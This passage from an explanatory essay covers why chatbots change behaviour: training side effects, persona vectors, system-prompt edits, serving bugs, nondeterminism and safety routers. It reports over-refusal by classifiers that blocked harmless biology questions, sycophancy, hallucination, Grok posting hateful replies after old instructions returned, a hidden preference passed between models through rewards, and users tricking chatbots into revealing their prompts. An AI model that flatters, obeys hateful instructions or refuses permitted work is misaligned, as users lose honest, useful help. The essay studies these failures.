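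This raises a difficulty for OpenAI's account. One of the more distinctive prompts described a playful mentor, much as Nerdy's did, and goblins were 62 percentage points more common under that prompt than under others. The model's earlier training may partly explain why goblins also appeared outside Nerdy. When the researchers first taught a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, and then trained it on goblins again under more distinctive prompts, the average gap fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. Something similar could happen when a developer reuses goblin-filled answers as general training examples, as in OpenAI's feedback loop. The first round of goblin training also made a different habit, sycophancy, spread more widely when the model learned it later.

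Developers can limit how much a trained habit spreads to other prompts. Zhao and colleagues penalized the model during training when its answers without a system prompt moved away from its earlier ones. With this penalty, the Qwen model mentioned goblins in 61% of its answers under the training prompt but only 4.5% under others. The experiment supports OpenAI's explanation but doesn't prove it, because it used example answers instead of rewards and models far smaller than ChatGPT's.

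A reward can also pass on a preference that nobody could spot by reading the answers. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had a small model write lists of invented words or numbers. A second model, which they had made to favour elephants or some other animal, scored the lists. The first model received only these scores from the second, yet its own preferences could shift towards the same animal. They found this shift in 17 of 48 set-ups. The shifts were small, and a typical one made the favoured animal only about 7% more likely relative to an alternative. They detected no transfer when the two models came from different families. Still, filtering out suspicious words, as OpenAI did with its creatures, would not catch a preference like this.

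### Measuring character inside the model

Companies learned about the flattery and the goblins by reading replies. Researchers can also look for a change of character in the model's internal activity. As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Chen, Arditi and colleagues showed in *Persona Vectors* (2025) that traits such as sycophancy correspond to directions in these numbers. The method, which Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe and adapt, has four steps:

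1. Write instructions that ask for the trait and others that ask for its opposite, such as flattery and frankness.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. Have another model score each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and discard the answers that don't fit.
4. Average the activations for each group of answers at one layer, and subtract one average from the other.

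The result is the persona vector:

persona vector = average with the trait − average with its opposite

Suppose each list held just two numbers, with averages of (4, 5) for flattering answers and (1, 1) for frank ones. The persona vector would be (3, 4), which has a length of √(3² + 4²) = 5. Now suppose further training moves the model's average on ordinary questions from (2, 2) to (3.2, 3.6), a change of (1.2, 1.6). To find how far the model has moved in the flattering direction, multiply the matching numbers, add the results and divide by the vector's length:

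(1.2 × 3 + 1.6 × 4) ÷ 5 = 2

The model has moved 2 units, or 40% of the distance between its frank and flattering answers. Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same. Chen and colleagues found that when training moved a model further along a trait's vector, its answers tended to show that trait more strongly. They could also use the vectors to flag training data likely to cause such a shift.

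Adding the vector to a model's activations while it writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. The vector therefore influences the model's answers, rather than only reflecting the text.

#### How much training data can move a trait

Training data can greatly change a model's character. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, trained three open models on data that displayed either sycophancy or hallucination (making things up). The models' scores for the trait in question rose from between 4% and 34% to between 89% and 100%. The researchers had chosen the data to produce the trait, so an ordinary update should have a much weaker effect.

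They also tested Chen and Arditi's recommended method for limiting the shift, in which developers add the persona vector to the model's activations during training and remove it afterwards. Because the added vector already supplies the trait, training is less likely to build it into the weights. The method worked only partly. With the vector at its highest strength, sycophancy fell to 28% in the Llama model but only to 76% in the larger Qwen model, and hallucination stayed at 70% or above in all three models. The method also changed how often the models complied with harmful requests, so a developer who corrects one trait this way may alter another without noticing.

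#### Where the traits come from

Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for persona vectors in saved copies of OLMo-3, an open model whose developers published versions from throughout its training. Usable vectors for traits such as sycophancy appeared within the first 0.22% of the initial text-prediction stage and still worked on the finished assistant. Post-training therefore mostly adjusted the strength of traits that OLMo-3 already represented. Sycophancy dropped mainly at the stage where the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers. If ChatGPT's models work in a similar way, the thumbs signal only had to strengthen a tendency to flatter that GPT-4o already had.

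The effect of adding one of these vectors can depend on the model, the trait and which other traits are being strengthened. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tested 53 traits in two open models. Some traits, such as being goal-oriented, were already so strong that adding their vectors made little difference. Hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy were among the easiest to increase. Of 19 general traits, 16 could be strengthened in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B but only 7 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, where several others barely changed. Strengthening two traits at once sometimes weakened both. Because the effects differ between models, it is risky to apply results from small open models to ChatGPT.

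These methods require access to a model's weights. Outside researchers can use them on Llama, Qwen or OLMo, but only OpenAI can use them on the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI reported no such measurements in its accounts of the flattery and the goblins.

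## Changes of prompt, settings and servers that users felt

The flattery and the goblins came from training, which changes a model's weights. A company can also change how a chatbot feels without retraining it, by rewriting the system prompt, lowering a setting or making a mistake on its servers. Users will notice the difference even though the model's name stays the same.

### What system prompts contain

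Anthropic publishes prompts for Claude's apps in an archive that goes back to July 2024 (Willison, 2026, *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*). Sometimes the prompt changes while the model stays the same. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, got a new prompt in January 2026, three months after its first.

In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026), Willison compared the prompts for Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. The new prompt tells Claude to answer briefly, giving only a high-level summary unless the user wants more, and bans the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Claude must not reproduce modern song lyrics, and once it has declined a request for them, it must also decline reworded versions for the rest of the conversation. If a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, Claude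 should recognise Sonic, decline to draw him and offer an original character. The old prompt let Claude end a conversation with an abusive user after one warning, but the new one instead says that Claude needn't apologise to people who are unnecessarily rude.

A user might find this Claude terser, stricter and less apologetic. But anyone who moved from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 got new weights as well as a new prompt, so comparing the two versions can't show how much of the difference came from the prompt.

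Some lines seem meant to correct habits left over from training. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, calls the ban on "honestly" a "hot fix", and guesses that Anthropic either struggled to train the habit out or noticed it too late. Other lines correct earlier prompts. Fable 5's prompt told Claude to write reports and explanations without bullet points, which Breunig partly blames for prose that read like a bulleted list squeezed into paragraphs. The new prompt allows lists where they help, but not in friendly or emotional chats. The old prompt also recommended one tool call, such as a search, for a single fact and five to ten for deeper research. The new one tells Claude to use only as many as it needs, perhaps because Claude had followed the numbers too literally.

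Anthropic publishes only one version of the prompt for each current model and keeps the others private. The published version is used in some chats with web search turned off. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about ending conversations, its answer included rules that aren't in the published prompt.

Users often make other companies' prompts public by tricking a chatbot into revealing them. People who read a leaked prompt can easily blame the wrong line. During the flattery episode of April 2025, *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) pointed to an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe". The instruction seemed an obvious cause, but OpenAI later confirmed that it wasn't. To find out what a line does, someone has to remove it and compare the results, a test that researchers call an ablation.

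### One name, several products

The same Claude model may give a longer answer to the same question through the developer interface, which lacks the app's request for brevity. Developer interfaces may have hidden instructions too. Willison found signs that GPT-5 received a hidden setting there for how wordy to be, though he could not confirm it.

The models can also differ. In October 2026, ChatGPT's Chat tab ran GPT-6 Sol for most paying users and GPT-6 Luna for Free and Go users, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). The Work and Codex sections had their own models. *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* (Levytam, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI began giving the Chat tab a version of GPT-6.2 Sol tuned for it. Someone who compares the app with the developer interface may therefore be comparing two sets of weights.

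A post on John D. Cook's blog describes two colleagues who asked ChatGPT essentially the same question, whether a developer could make an OpenAI model reason for longer. ChatGPT told one that it was impossible, but told the other that it was possible and which interface to use. The post lists the wording, personal instructions and conversation history among the possible causes, but the colleagues had no easy way to find out which one had changed the answer.

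### ChatGPT's personalities

Users can change ChatGPT's manner themselves. Besides the default, OpenAI offers six personalities: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. A new choice applies to all chats, including existing ones, so the tone can change partway through a conversation. Saved memories and the user's own instructions can override the choice, so someone who picks Quirky but has asked for serious answers may see little of that personality.

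OpenAI says that a personality affects how ChatGPT communicates but not its abilities or safety rules. It also shouldn't affect the things ChatGPT makes. If a user asks for code with the Friendly personality selected, the code should be ordinary, though the introduction may be friendlier.

Manner and substance are not always easy to separate. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user writes that someone read their message an hour ago and asks, "Am I overthinking this?" The Candid personality replies, "Probably, yeah", and says that people get pulled into meetings. Professional also says yes and offers to check the message. Efficient replies that "without more data you cannot conclude anything". Two of these personalities would reassure a worried user, while the third would refuse to guess. OpenAI picked a single reply from each, so chance may explain part of the difference.

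A personality can involve training as well as a prompt. Nerdy, the retired personality behind the goblins, had a reward signal of its own.

### Old instructions in Grok

In July 2025 a few lines of text had much worse effects on Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated the software that prepares posts for Grok to read. The update accidentally brought back old instructions, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Grok posted hateful replies and called itself "MechaHitler". The instructions were live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot.

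xAI then ran ablations to find the lines responsible. Willison (2025) reproduces the three that it blamed:

- Grok was told that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It was told to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply.
- It was told to reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging.

xAI concluded that these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to reinforce whatever views a thread already contained. In a thread full of hate speech, matching the tone meant producing more of it.

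In a statement quoted in Wccftech's *Grok meltdown*, xAI called the cause of the episode "independent of the underlying language model". That fairly describes the trigger, since the instructions had changed and the model had not. But a model's training also determines how far it will follow bad instructions, and a differently trained model might have refused to write such posts.

xAI put Grok's new prompt on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It had to edit the prompt again within days. When users asked Grok 4 what it thought about a controversial subject, it sometimes searched for the opinions of xAI's owner, Elon Musk. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that xAI responded by changing the system prompt.

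### ChatGPT and people's names

In September 2026, some users complained that ChatGPT addressed them by name at the start of nearly every reply. After GPT-6.2 arrived in late November, others complained that it never used their names. One reported that ChatGPT hadn't used their name in six conversations, although it knew the name. *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that OpenAI began rolling out a fix in December. OpenAI's Justin Bleuel wrote that the company had "asked the previous model to use names less often" and had overcorrected.

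This could describe a prompt or training. The word "asked" suggests an instruction, and ChatGPT told some users it had one, but its claim is weak evidence because chatbots can invent instructions. When Grok began bringing up false claims about South Africa in May 2025, it also described an instruction in its prompt. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* warns that Grok was not a reliable source on this.

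If OpenAI did use an instruction, it may have written it for an earlier model and left it in place for GPT-6.2. Breunig describes a similar problem with Claude, where detailed instructions that had worked with older models gave poor results with Fable and Opus 5. Newer models may follow such instructions more closely. But OpenAI had also tuned a version of GPT-6.2 for the Chat tab, and that training could have reduced its use of names. An instruction seems somewhat more likely, but Bleuel's message isn't enough to be sure.

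### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for programmers, in which Claude reads and edits files and runs commands. In March and April 2026, many users complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. These changes did not affect the developer interface.

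| Change | In force (2026) | Models | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Less thorough work |
| Caching bug | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness and repetition |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Lower coding quality |

#### Less thinking by default

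At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that Claude Code appeared to have frozen. Anthropic found in tests that medium effort made answers slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks. It made medium the default and explained why in a message inside the product.

Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. They were right about its behaviour, though the model was just as capable and anyone could switch back to high effort. Most people never did, even after Anthropic made the setting more prominent, so they were judging the model by a default they hadn't chosen. On 7 April, Anthropic restored high effort as the default in response to the complaints.

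#### Lost reasoning

Claude's earlier reasoning, including its reasons for each edit, normally stays in the conversation history. Anthropic's servers discard their stored calculations for that history after a period of inactivity. If the user then returns, the model has to process the whole history again, which is slow and uses more of the user's allowance.

To reduce this cost, Anthropic decided to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug made the software keep deleting it at every turn for the rest of the session. Suppose Claude had worked out that a shop's website must apply discounts before tax, and had edited a file accordingly. After the user's lunch break, the edit would still be in the history but the reason for it would be gone, so Claude might undo the edit or work out the rule again. The repeated deletions also made the stored calculations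 useless, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

Anthropic calls these long-idle sessions a "corner case", but for some people they were ordinary. Willison (2026) wrote in a post also titled *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that he had 11 such sessions open, and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new ones.

#### A 25-word limit

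Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot, which Anthropic says makes it better at hard problems but also uses more tokens. When Anthropic released the model on 16 April, it added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more.

Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm from the limit. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider range of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the limit on 20 April. A model that works step by step uses its own earlier text as context, so limiting that text could affect the work as well as the tone.

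A drop this small is hard to detect. If Claude solves 80% of tasks without the limit and 77% with it, a tester would need about 2,900 tasks under each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. A single user could not have reliably noticed it from a few days' work, although some may have seen larger effects on particular tasks.

#### Why the complaints looked vague

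The three changes affected different people at different times. A programmer who always used high effort and started a new session for each task would have noticed nothing until 16 April. A programmer who returned to old sessions would have found Claude forgetful from 26 March. Between 10 and 16 April, someone with up-to-date software would have had none of the three problems. Together, the complaints looked like a general decline that came and went. Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback.

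Anthropic's own staff were poorly placed to find the caching bug because many used internal versions of Claude Code. Even when they tested the public version, an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid the bug in most sessions. The bug had also passed human and automated code reviews. Anthropic later gave the faulty code to Opus 4.7, which found the bug when it could see enough of the surrounding software, and to Opus 4.6, which did not find it.

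### Three server faults

An earlier report, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, describes faults in August and September 2025 on the servers that ran Claude. The faults changed how the servers handled requests or picked tokens, but did not change the model's weights.

#### Messages sent to the wrong servers

From 5 August, Anthropic's software sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that the company was preparing for much longer conversations. These servers gave worse answers, though Anthropic does not explain why. At first the fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread work among its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

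The routing was "sticky", meaning that once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, later messages in the exchange were likely to go there too. Imagine 100 people who each send 20 messages during that worst hour. If the software chose a server afresh for each message, the chance that all 20 went to the right place would be:

0.84²⁰ ≈ 0.03

About 97 of the 100 people would get at least one bad reply, and on average each would get about three. If each person were always routed to the same server, 16 people would get only bad replies and the other 84 would get none.

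| Share of requests misrouted | A fresh choice for each message | Completely sticky routing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 15% of users get at least one bad reply | 0.8% of users get only bad replies |
| 16% | 97% of users get at least one bad reply | 16% of users get only bad replies |

The total number of bad replies is the same either way, but users' experiences are very different. With sticky routing, a few users are certain that the chatbot has become much worse, while most see no problem. Anthropic's actual routing was somewhere between the two extremes. During the incident, about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Anthropic says that reports were contradictory because some users continued to see normal performance while many others had problems.

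#### Stray characters and missing words

On 25 August Anthropic misconfigured some of its servers, which then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An English reply might contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code might have obvious errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 for about eight.

The remaining fault sometimes removed the most likely token. Anthropic had added a workaround for a version of this problem in December 2024, when parts of a calculation ran at different levels of precision and produced different top tokens. In August 2025 it rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the underlying problem. Removing the workaround exposed a fault in the compiler, the software that translates code for Google's chips. A shortcut for finding the most likely tokens now sometimes returned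 completely wrong results.

In the collapsed cake example, losing "Sorry" would raise the probabilities of "The" and "Cakes" from 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4. The reply would lose its sympathetic opening but still make sense. Losing a token that was almost certain, such as "America" after "the United States of", would be more serious. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Opus 3 and Sonnet 4. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and even turning on debugging tools could change the result.

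#### Why the tests missed them

Anthropic's tests didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the company didn't immediately connect them with that day's routine change to the servers. It has since developed more sensitive tests and promised to run them continuously on the systems customers use.

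### Why answers vary even at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero removes random sampling, but the same prompt often still gets different answers, even when nothing is broken. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes this to a combination of rounding and batching.

Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and the same happens with the second 4, so the answer is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8 = 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

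Servers process several users' requests together in a batch. Busier servers tend to use larger batches, and the software may add numbers in a different order depending on the batch size. Other people's traffic can therefore slightly change the token probabilities in a user's reply, although none of their text gets into it. This usually makes no difference, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, it can reverse their ranking, and the rest of the reply may change.

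Thinking Machines Lab gave one of Alibaba's Qwen models the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of the calculations, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the change increased the time for a batch of requests from 26 seconds to 42.

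Some engineers had offered a different explanation, that the order of additions depends on which part of a chip happens to finish first. Thinking Machines Lab accepts that this can happen in some programs but argues that it doesn't happen in the calculations a language model normally uses to write a reply. Hydari and Iqbal also consider the older explanation incomplete.

Both answers about Feynman's birthplace were correct, but rounding can also affect whether an answer is right. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. One reasoning model's score varied with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points on a set of competition mathematics problems, but only about one point on a larger set. Its answers also varied greatly in length. Models that reason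 at length are more affected because an early difference can grow over more text. When the researchers used more precise arithmetic, the variation almost disappeared.

These results come from small models, and companies may run their largest ones differently. Even so, when a user gets a good answer in the morning and a bad one in the afternoon, the difference may have started where two possible next words were almost equally likely.

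### Do companies secretly weaken their models?

When a chatbot seems to get worse, users often suspect the company has weakened it to save money. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) quotes a commenter who thought Anthropic had deleted old reasoning to cut costs and was using "latency" as "a convenient excuse". Some users felt "gaslit" because the company's first response implied that nothing was wrong. Anthropic acknowledged to *Fortune* that computing power was in short supply across the industry.

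Anthropic confirmed in its reports that many of the complaints had a real basis, but denied making its models worse on purpose. In 2025 it said that it never reduces a model's quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. In 2026 it wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models".

The 2026 denial is narrower than it may sound. Anthropic did not change the model, but it deliberately lowered Claude Code's default effort after its own tests had shown that doing so slightly reduced intelligence. It told users about the change. Users who felt in March that a company decision had made the product worse were right. The motives are hard to separate, because less reasoning shortens waits and makes users' allowances last longer, but also reduces Anthropic's computing costs.

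Batching doesn't contradict the 2025 denial, which was about quality. Server load can change an answer's wording, and occasionally whether it is correct, but there is no obvious reason why rounding should make answers worse on average.

Outsiders can check some of this. InfoQ describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files, containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had moved from researching a problem first towards editing files first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. That fits the changes Anthropic later described, and it is much better evidence than an impression. But such records can show only that behaviour changed, not what the company intended, and part of the shift could be due to a change in the kind of work people were doing.

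Other outside evidence is weaker. One user reported that the prompt still contained the length limit after Anthropic said it had removed the limit, and that Claude's work improved with a script to counteract it. InfoQ treats this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, although the evidence is one person's judgement of their own fix. Users also noticed that Claude Code passed some tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected, and that they could see when this happened only in detailed logs. Anthropic's report doesn't cover this use of Haiku.

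To test the 2025 denial directly, testers would ask the same model the same questions, with checkable answers, at busy and quiet hours, keeping the effort setting fixed. They would need to repeat the test many times, because chance and rounding also change the scores. If the model consistently did worse at busy hours, something would be wrong, though testers couldn't tell from the scores whether the cause was a secret policy or a bug. They would also have to use the product that people were complaining about. In March and April 2026, a test of Claude through the developer interface would have missed all three problems in Claude Code.

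## Safety systems that change which model answers

During the 2025 server faults, Anthropic accidentally sent some messages to the wrong machines. Companies also redirect messages on purpose when their software detects a topic they consider risky. The user then gets a reply from a model they didn't choose, and may attribute the difference to the chatbot's mood or ability.

### What each safeguard looks like from outside

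If a student asks a chatbot how snake venom lowers blood pressure, and the company behind it is wary of questions about toxins, what the student notices depends on the company's safeguard.

| Safeguard | What happens | What the student notices |
|---|---|---|
| Trained caution | The model hedges, declines or answers only the safe part | A wary chatbot with its usual voice |
| Blocking classifier | Separate software stops the reply | A notice or error, sometimes halfway through an answer |
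| Router | Another model answers this one message | A change of tone that may be gone by the next message |
| Fallback in Claude's apps | Another model answers and stays for the rest of the chat | A notice, then a slightly different chatbot |
| Unannounced weakening | The same model answers, with its effectiveness reduced | Perhaps a worse answer, with no explanation |

Over-refusal (declining harmless requests) can come from separate software as well as from caution trained into the model's weights. Claude Fable 5 is a clear example. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model itself very rarely refused harmless prompts in tests covering the company's usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. Yet when Anthropic launched it, classifiers blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic also gave a few trusted partners the same weights under the name Claude Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity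 safeguards. A security researcher could therefore have found Fable evasive and Mythos forthcoming.

### Emotional messages in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced on 2 September 2025 that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those where a user shows signs of acute distress, to one of its slower reasoning models, regardless of which model the user had picked. In OpenAI's tests, reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently and had been harder to manipulate. As background, heise online's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* reports that OpenAI was also facing lawsuits claiming that ChatGPT had helped a teenager to die by suicide.

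Many users learned of the routing only on 27 September, when someone examined the technical data that accompanies ChatGPT's replies and found that some came from "gpt-5-chat-safety", a model nobody had selected. The next day, a user published *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025), a study of 48 exchanges with ChatGPT, which Lex had named Nexus. The request "Distil that last reply for me" went to GPT-5, the model Lex had chosen, but "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" went to the safety model, as did an affectionate remark and a question about what Nexus thought.

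The model names are good evidence that ChatGPT was switching models in conversations that showed no distress. Lex also concluded that any emotional or personal wording triggers the router, but 48 exchanges from one tester aren't enough to establish that. The two requests to distil a reply presumably came at different points in the conversation, and the router may have taken earlier messages into account. Still, The Decoder reported that other users got similar results and that some identified a second hidden model that seemed to handle requests about possibly illegal acts.

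Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded on 28 September in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. He said OpenAI was testing a system that could switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", a much broader description than "acute distress". The system worked message by message, each switch was temporary, and ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. Someone who talked about a bereavement and a recipe in the same chat could have received answers in a different style for each subject.

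Paying users objected that OpenAI was overruling their choice of model without telling them. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who called the menu of models "basically UI theater". Nobody could turn the routing off. In a forum thread, *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a subscriber paying to use GPT-4o complained that getting a more limited and filtered model had disrupted ongoing projects. Without the explanation from OpenAI's support staff, that subscriber could easily have concluded that GPT-4o itself had become colder.

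#### The case for routing

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published a month later, gives figures that support intervening. It estimates how often users show signs of serious trouble and reports clinicians' comparison of an updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o on deliberately difficult conversations.

| Signs of | Users in a given week | Messages | Undesired answers, compared with GPT-4o |
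|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 39% fewer |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 52% fewer |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 42% fewer |

The percentages of users are small, but 0.15% is 1,500 people in every million. The comparison with GPT-4o matters because many of the complaining users wanted to keep that model. Moving a suicidal user's conversation from GPT-4o to the updated GPT-5 should reduce the risk of a bad answer.

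The figures are a weaker defence of what users encountered in September, because the updated GPT-5 came out afterwards. On one of OpenAI's own tests, the August version gave the desired kind of answer in only 27% of difficult mental health conversations, compared with 92% for the update. OpenAI gave no separate result for the hidden safety model. The company also decided what counted as a desired answer, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

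A router that looks for rare messages will also catch many harmless ones, as OpenAI points out by comparing it to a test for a rare disease. Take 10,000 messages, of which 5 show signs of suicidal thinking, in line with OpenAI's estimate. Suppose, to choose some round numbers, that a classifier catches 90% of those 5 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

correct flags = 0.9 × 5 = 4.5

false flags = 0.01 × 9,995 ≈ 100

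About 96% of the flagged messages would be false alarms, even though the classifier judged 99% of the harmless messages correctly. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless messages, about 69% of the flagged messages would still be false alarms. Most people whose messages such a router redirects would be right that they didn't need redirecting, though the router would still reach most of those who did. OpenAI's figures count poor answers to people in trouble but don't measure how false alarms affect everyone else.

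#### How ChatGPT handles these conversations now

OpenAI soon stopped sending sensitive conversations to a reasoning model when the user had selected GPT-5 Auto or a model that doesn't reason, according to its *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025). In January 2026 the company began estimating which accounts belong to people under 18, so that it could give teenagers stricter protections and "treat adults like adults" (*Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). On 13 February it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT (*Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*), which ended the dispute over access to that model in the app.

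OpenAI's more recent *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to be cautious and giving it extra context, and doesn't mention a router. The training teaches ChatGPT to notice warning signs that build up over a conversation. The extra context comes from "safety summaries", short notes that a separate model writes about worrying things in earlier chats. OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when there is a serious risk of suicide, self-harm or harm to others. Some routing may remain, since older models can still reroute certain requests for safety.

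With these summaries, the chatbot can be cautious from the start of a new chat because of something the user wrote in a previous one. OpenAI tested this on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, with risky situations spread over several chats. Safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries, which suggests most people won't notice them.

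### Claude's visible fallbacks

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it added classifiers that flagged requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, and sent them to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said it had made the classifiers overcautious to release the model sooner, and that they would sometimes flag harmless requests. On average, they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

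If the rate were 5% for everybody, a person with 14 sessions a week would have about an even chance of at least one fallback:

1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51

But the rate varied greatly with the subject. A biology student would have gotten answers from Opus constantly and a novelist hardly ever, so the two could have described Fable very differently.

Biology is difficult for safety systems because the same knowledge can be used to treat people or to harm them. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed after isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. The company judged that Fable could substantially help someone trying to make a biological weapon, and that such a person could disguise the work as ordinary research. It therefore accepted many false alarms, including on everyday questions about symptoms and laboratory results.

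An innocent request can also cause a fallback if it comes with a document about dangerous subjects, because the classifiers check the document too. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, describes being unable to ask Fable about its own system card, which discusses weapons and hacking at length. Opus 4.8 answered instead and "did a fine job". Mowshowitz points out that people who disliked the fallbacks could have used Opus for everything, as they had before Fable came out. For most work, getting Fable 95% of the time was an improvement.

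On 7 August, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier with one retrained on new examples, after rewriting the rules that distinguish permitted from restricted requests and consulting experts about them. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%, so someone who had run into 20 a month could now expect about three. A user who found Fable overcautious about health in July and more relaxed in late August would have noticed a real change, but it came from the classifier rather than the model. Researchers in virology, toxicology or molecular design would have noticed much less of a change, because many requests in those fields still go to another model.

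By December 2026, Anthropic had extended fallbacks to some of its Opus models. The table shows which model takes over a restricted request. It draws on Anthropic's current rules for Fable and its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

| Model the user chose | Biology | Offensive cybersecurity | Building frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
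| Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | No fallback | Opus 4.8 | No fallback |

The classifier programmers are most likely to trigger is the one for cybersecurity. Anthropic warns Fable users to expect frequent fallbacks even on routine security work, whereas Opus 5 and 5.5 will check source code for weaknesses. As of September, the company's false alarm rates were lowest for biology, distillation and frontier AI development, which implies that they were higher for cybersecurity. Anthropic has also begun to consider how much it trusts an account, so two people who ask the same question may be treated differently.

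Users can turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can decide whether to send it to the weaker model. Turning off switching doesn't unblock the request, but it prevents the model from changing without the user noticing. ChatGPT users could not prevent such changes in September 2025.

### The safeguard that gave no notice

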